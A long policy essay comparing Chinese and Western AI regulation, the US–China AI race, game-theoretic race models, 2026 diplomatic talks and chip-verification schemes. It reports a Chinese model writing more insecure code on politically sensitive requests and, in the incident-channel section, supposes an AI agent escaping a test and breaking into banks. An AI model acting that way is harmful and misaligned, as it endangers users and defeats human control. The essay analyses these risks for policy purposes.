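China regulates its AI developers quite heavily. It has no single AI law, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a series of narrower rules, each aimed at a particular technology or use. The main rule for chatbots, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and use lawful training data. To train on personal information, they need people's consent or another legal basis. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also assess its security and file it with the internet regulator.

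The rules exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A lab can therefore keep working on its next model while the regulator reviews the last one.

A Chinese national standard lists 31 risks that developers have to test for, mostly related to content. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, developers can run these tests themselves or choose someone else to, but the authorities also run their own before a launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, reports that a model must respond acceptably to at least 90 percent of a 2,000-question test set and wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions. The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

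China has since added more rules. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry labels, some visible to users and some hidden in the file. An ethics review system began in March 2026, and rules for AI companions took effect in July. In April the regulator started a nationwide campaign against companies that hadn't filed their services, labelled their content or met other requirements.

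None of this has stopped companies from launching products. CEIAS counted 611 filed services and 306 registered apps in November 2025. Registered apps typically build on a model that someone else has filed. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), put the totals at 1,245 services and 955 apps by 31 October 2026. In about a year, the number of filed services had doubled and the number of registered apps had tripled.

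For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posing as a student entrepreneur asked online vendors what they would charge to prepare a regulatory filing for a model. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). These are a few sellers' opening prices, and they exclude the engineering needed to make a model pass. Some local governments subsidize companies that have filed, and the subsidy can exceed the fee.

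Delay is the bigger burden. A review usually takes two to five months, and a company that fails may have to start again, which can delay a launch by as much as a year. Large companies can plan around this, but a small team must meet the same requirements as Alibaba with much less money to keep it running while it waits.

### What censorship does to Chinese models

Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (July 2024) summarised press reports that content reviews were slowing Chinese AI. Companies reportedly had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. Chinese models are now about three months behind the frontier, so the reviews can't have held back their general ability very much.

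The harm is easier to see in answers about politics. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 soon began praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On sensitive topics, it switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek's model did so in about a quarter. On the ten worst topics, the four models did so in an average of 24 percent of answers in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. An AI model scored the answers and each question ran only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

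*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* similarly reports that Chinese models refused more often and gave more inaccurate answers on 145 political questions. It cautions that such a comparison can't prove that regulation is the cause. Counting refusals may also miss much of the censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds that Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, deflect political requests more often than they openly refuse them.

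CEIAS also cites work by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Severe flaws became up to 50 percent more likely when the request mentioned something politically sensitive, such as that the code was for use in Tibet. If political training can damage unrelated skills such as coding, foreign businesses have a reason to care about it too.

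Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some Chinese officials, too, are reluctant to regulate too much in case their country falls behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing tightens ideological control when it feels strong and puts growth first when it doesn't. Chinese developers may therefore face stricter rules as their models improve.

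### What democracies require

| Rules | Main duties for leading developers | Official review before launch? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | File the service, assess its security, control and label content | Yes, if it could influence public opinion | In force since August 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No | In force since January 2026 |
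| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Document the model, respect copyright, assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models | No | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

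A safety framework describes how a company tests for and limits severe risks. The three state laws mostly require developers to write one, follow it and tell officials when something goes badly wrong. The EU requires more, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so on paper they don't favour those companies over American ones there.

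Nobody has good measurements of what any of these four laws costs developers. Two haven't taken effect, and California's is less than a year old. New York's law, for example, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a company of that size hired 20 people at $500,000 each to comply, it would spend $10 million a year, or 2 percent of its revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same team would cost 0.02 percent. The largest developers have already promised the White House to hire outside auditors, so Illinois's audits may not add much to their costs.

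On paper, China's rules are stricter than any of these. Chinese regulators have mostly looked for forbidden political content and paid less attention to dangers such as help with biological weapons, but waiting for approval delays a company just as much either way.

### How companies use the race with China

American companies have used competition from China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of users. According to Transformer, he argued that if the United States held back its companies' work on technologies like facial recognition, they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Chinese companies did have an advantage in facial recognition, though a good part of it came from police cameras.

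In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has much lighter requirements.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The head of one technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", according to Arbel and Tokson, and advertisements for it said "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

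The industry then put more money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, a type of political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs and funded a group that ran advertisements about the AI race.

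Companies also cite China when they want something other than lighter rules. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In its advice on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright limits on training data. Nvidia says America wins by selling chips abroad, while Amodei says it wins by withholding them from China. Since the goal of beating China is used to support such different requests, it is little help in choosing between them.

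Most of these companies stand to gain from the policies they recommend. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false, and some of the people making them plainly believe them. The companies' critics also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, which also has close links to Anthropic.

### When rules could cost the lead

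The case against regulation is stronger when the lead is short. Suppose a rule delays every American release by *w* months and slows American research by a fraction *s*. If China keeps its own pace, an initial lead of *L* months shrinks after *T* months to

*L* − *w* − *sT*.

If regulation caused a one-month delay and slowed American labs by 5 percent, a three-month lead would shrink to 1.4 months after a year. The delay is a one-time loss, but the slowdown accumulates and would erase a three-month lead by itself in five years. If Chinese labs mostly follow American ones, they would slow down too, and the loss would be smaller.

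A badly designed rule could eliminate most or all of the United States' lead in publicly available models, for example by copying China's reviews and making every new model wait two to five months. Vague rules can also slow a company that is trying to obey them, because its lawyers will advise it to wait. And if fifty states wrote conflicting rules, developers might have to build different versions of their products or avoid some states, which would hurt smaller companies most.

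The state laws in the table are far from that. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but a developer that meets New York's will normally meet both. The worry about conflicting state rules is reasonable, and a single federal law would address it better than ten years without state rules.

So far, nothing suggests that SB 53 has slowed any AI developer down. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times faster a month or two after the law took effect. Progress might have been even faster without the law, so this can't show that it caused no delay, but it does rule out a dramatic slowdown.

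Critics often link Europe's shortage of leading AI developers to its much stricter rules. But Europe was well behind before the AI Act's duties for model developers began, and it also has less computing power and no cloud company on the American scale. The European Commission evidently takes some of the criticism seriously, because in November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants.

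One of the clearest examples of government action slowing American AI is the export-control order against Fable 5, which took Anthropic's best public model away from its customers for 18 days. Another is the long wait developers face for building permits and connections to the electricity grid, while China adds power plants quickly. These examples have little to do with safety laws. People who fear that regulation will make the United States lose its lead have a better case against those delays than against a requirement to publish a safety plan.

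## What racing does to safety and whether rivals can agree

Competition can weaken safety work even if no government relaxes a rule. A company that expects a rival to launch next week may test its own model for five days instead of thirty. If the rival does the same, both take risks that neither would have taken without a competitor.

### A model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster.

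How much risk a team accepts depends on its hostility to the others, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and both know this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, it scores 0.5. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.1. It would then have a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster, but it takes the gamble because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.3. It then scores 0.6, which the follower could match only by taking no precautions, and that would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins the race, but with a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

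In general, when everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is

*s* = Δ/*e*,

where Δ is its lead over the second team, and *s* can't go above 1. If hostility falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader in the example can afford a safety level of 0.6. At 0.3 or below, it can be completely safe.

The paper also has formulas for the average risk. The table applies them to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

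| Teams | Hostility | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. Teams take more risks when they know that they are weak or that a rival is close. A team that knows neither chooses a moderate level of safety, or a high one if hostility is low.

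People who want a large American lead can cite this model in support. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. The formula supports this, since doubling the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 also doubles its safety level.

But the formula also includes hostility, so a policy that widens the lead by 20 percent and raises hostility by 40 percent leaves the winner less safe. A company's caution also depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which for a leading American company is usually another American company. A three-month lead over China does little to make Anthropic more cautious if OpenAI is three weeks behind. Using the American lead to improve safety therefore requires a way to slow all the American companies together, such as the legal speed limits that Amodei proposed in November.

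The model's numbers shouldn't be taken literally. It assumes every precaution slows development, but some safety work improves the product, because customers want an AI system that does what they ask. It also assumes one finish line and one winner, but real companies release many systems and can learn from small accidents before a large one.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Unlike the teams in this model, countries can make agreements. Whether they would keep them depends on what each would do if it trusted the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman treated the contest as a stag hunt, in which that trust is enough for both to hold back. Many people who favour racing see something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race anyway.

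The two tables below differ only in how much a country gets from racing alone. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

**Stag hunt**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first table shows a stag hunt, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. Each country does best by matching the other's choice, so reassurance can solve the problem. The second table shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Avoiding that outcome takes an agreement with some penalty for breaking it.

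Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also think AI is more like a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The two philosophers point out that one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. For them, the "stag" is partly the gains from trade and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because each side overestimates the threat from the other.

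That fits AI in hospitals better than AI in armies, where the game depends on a few disputed facts. If a country that raced alone could dominate its rival permanently, the 4 in the second table may be too low. If that country would probably lose control of its own system, even the 2 in the first table is too high. If the other country could notice and catch up within months, racing alone would bring only a brief advantage before both were racing.

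Babic and Wong contrast the stag hunt with a third game, chicken, using the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff. In chicken, the worst outcome for both players comes when neither gives way. AI competition would be a game of chicken if a race between two hurried governments were likely to end in catastrophe, because even losing would then be better than racing. Each government would have a reason to look reckless in the hope that the other would back down.

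The two governments may not see their competition the same way. An American official who expects superintelligence soon may see a prisoner's dilemma, while a Chinese official who thinks it is decades away sees ordinary industrial competition and no reason for an agreement.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

A country that arms itself purely for defence can still frighten its neighbour, which then arms too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when attacking is easier than defending. Defensive and offensive work on AI is hard to tell apart. Engineers can use a model to find and fix flaws in their own country's software, but the same model can find flaws in a rival's. A data centre used to design medicines also looks the same in satellite images as one used to plan cyberattacks.

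Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. They warn of corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. Critics often go further and say that talking about a race creates one. A speaker quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* calls the contest between the US and China "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She adds that if nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule left is not to slow down or help anyone else speed up.

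The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a useful test because historians now know what each side had. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The true number was probably four. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built so many at home that it overtook the American total around the end of the decade.

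So a false belief did help to start a missile build-up. The belief came partly from American talk, but also from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union was responding more to American missiles in silos than to Kennedy's speeches.

People who favour racing say that China, too, responds to actions more than words. When the United States restricted chip sales in 2022, China put more effort into making its own chips and later restricted mineral exports. It would very likely have done so even if no American official had ever said "race". Gentler actions haven't reversed this. Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing* (Stan, 2026).

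China's record also counts against the strongest version of the claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. American companies and officials have talked about a race since 2017, but this seems to have had little effect on China's main state plan for AI, which still puts adoption ahead of superintelligence.

Rhetoric probably has more effect at home than abroad. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains how a politician who presents something as a threat to a nation's existence gains permission for urgent measures that would normally be unacceptable. According to Transformer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this way against AI safety regulation, writing that Chinese dominance was "the single greatest risk of AI". If such arguments persuade a legislature to fund a crash programme or drop a safety rule, the rival then has an action to respond to.

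Suspicion also affects how each side interprets friendly gestures. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared Beijing was getting ahead.

### Has competition weakened safety work?

The best evidence that racing has weakened safety comes from American companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check a new model before launch. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People involved blamed the pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient.

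In the same month OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. In February 2026 Anthropic, which was founded to be cautious, dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors predicted.

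Chinese competition has had some effect too. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some releases, though he didn't say that the company would test them less.

Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than imperfect alignment shows that at least one government has explicitly accepted some safety risk to move faster. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies have used a "purported AI arms race" to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones and so speed up military adoption. It doesn't measure how many more failures have resulted.

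There is also evidence that competition doesn't always weaken safety. Anthropic gave up revenue when it kept Mythos Preview from general release. Competition can reward caution, since banks and hospitals don't want to buy a model that leaks data. Shorter tests may also partly reflect more frequent releases, each of which changes less. A company that releases ten models a year and tests each for a week does ten weeks of testing, though that is still less than half the testing time GPT-4 received.

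Competition has fairly clearly led AI companies to shorten some safety tests and weaken some safety promises. It is much harder to show that this has caused serious harm, partly because nobody knows what longer tests would have found. Most of the documented pressure on American companies has come from their American rivals, so the United States could reduce much of it with rules that apply to all of them, without waiting for China.

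### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments had talked about AI before Trump's second term. In San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

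Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls hadn't come up. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He again kept export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two countries held their first AI dialogue within that round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

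Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses the term AI.

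This matters more for the incidents than for the name. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to use the channel for. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The next round was due by the end of that month, but by early December there seems to have been no public report that it took place.

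Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting that year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting during a new dispute over chips. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Any agreement soon will therefore probably be narrow and between the two countries alone.

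Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". He didn't define "major", and the term could exclude most drones. He also said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he saw no conflict between the two positions.

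He may be right about that. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still went ahead. The governments have kept the talks going by leaving out the subject they disagree on most. As a result, they can't yet use the talks to trade anything valuable, such as easier access to chips in return for inspections.

The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could make the channel much more useful just by agreeing there on who answers it and which incidents count.

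### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an AI agent developed in China escapes during a test and starts breaking into American banks. American officials couldn't easily tell whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt warning from China, with the agent's technical details, would help the banks stop it and make retaliation less likely. China would want the same warning if an American agent were breaking into Chinese banks.

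A government could attack on purpose and call it an accident, so a warning is most believable when it comes before the victim notices anything and includes enough information to stop the damage. Such a warning could embarrass the sender and reveal what its models can do. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

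*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact. The United States also has a competitive reason to talk. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, though Chinese officials presumably learn something about America's too.

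### Which agreements could hold

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed three arms agreements. The first set rules for warships that met at sea. It had no inspectors, but it worked because neither navy wanted collisions and each could see what the other's ships did. The second limited long-range missiles, which satellites could count, and forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. The third was the convention banning biological weapons, which also had no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards in laboratories that looked like ordinary ones.

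An agreement between rivals is most likely to last when cheating brings little advantage or is easy to detect. AI agreements vary a lot in how much a cheater would gain and how easily others could detect it.

| Agreement | What a cheat could gain | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of AI accidents | Little beyond avoiding embarrassment | Practice calls; damage that outsiders can see |
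| Keep humans in major military decisions | Faster reactions in a war | Hardly at all from outside |
| Test models before release | A few weeks' head start | Audits; tests of the released model |
| Limit compute for training | Possibly a large lead | Satellites, power use, chip records, inspections |
| Limit AI's role in AI research | Possibly a lasting lead | Inspectors inside companies |

A country could secretly break the promise to keep humans in military decisions with a few lines of software, just as it could secretly break the biological weapons convention. The promise has a better chance of holding than the convention because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war. Those reasons could weaken if an enemy's AI reacted much faster than people could.

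An agreement to test open-weight models would be the easiest to check, since anyone can download a model and see whether its safeguards work. Both governments also have an interest in keeping hacking tools away from criminals, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a serious agreement might have to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. China would lose more from that than the United States would, because it relies more on open models to win foreign users.

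*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, argues that traditional arms control is badly suited to AGI. One alternative it offers is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Separating them would be hard because the same model can serve both.

### Counting chips

Limits on training are the most important to verify and the most studied. Large training runs need many chips in a few places, and chips are easier to track than ideas. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how those chips are used. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep its data, its code and copies of the weights from different stages. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, rerun short stretches of the training and check whether the results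 matched the fingerprints.

Random checks can work well on chips that a country has declared. If 1 percent of them are being used to break the rules, inspecting 100 at random gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and inspecting 300 gives a 95 percent chance. Inspectors would also need to check the chips without learning the developer's secrets, and no government has tried such a system on a frontier model.

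Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling implies that China may have about a million restricted Nvidia chips, and nobody outside China knows exactly where they are. China is also making more of its own. American inspectors would need a reliable total before they could tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. Export controls therefore make verification harder, because smugglers and their customers hide chips that would have been recorded under open trade. But the controls could also help verification if the United States kept much better track of the chips it allows abroad.

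A limit on compute would also weaken over time. If training methods become twice as efficient each year, a developer can train an equally good model next year with half the compute, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Suppose each country in the prisoner's dilemma above collects its points every month. A country that secretly races gains one extra point a month until it is caught. The agreement then collapses, and the country loses two points a month. If it is caught after three months, it has gained three points, which it loses within the next six weeks. Most governments would then see little reason to cheat.

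The threat to end the agreement deters cheating only if three months of secret racing can't produce a permanent advantage, and during rapid self-improvement it might. Verification has to be faster when AI improves faster, so an inspection system would be much easier to set up before self-improvement takes off than during it.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams in their model take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but this is a weak argument against inspections. Inspectors would mainly check what a rival is doing, and the model has no agreements for them to check. Teams in the model also estimate the odds correctly even when they don't know their rivals' capabilities. Americans in 1960 knew little about Soviet missiles and badly overestimated their number, so better information would have given them less reason to build so many of their own.
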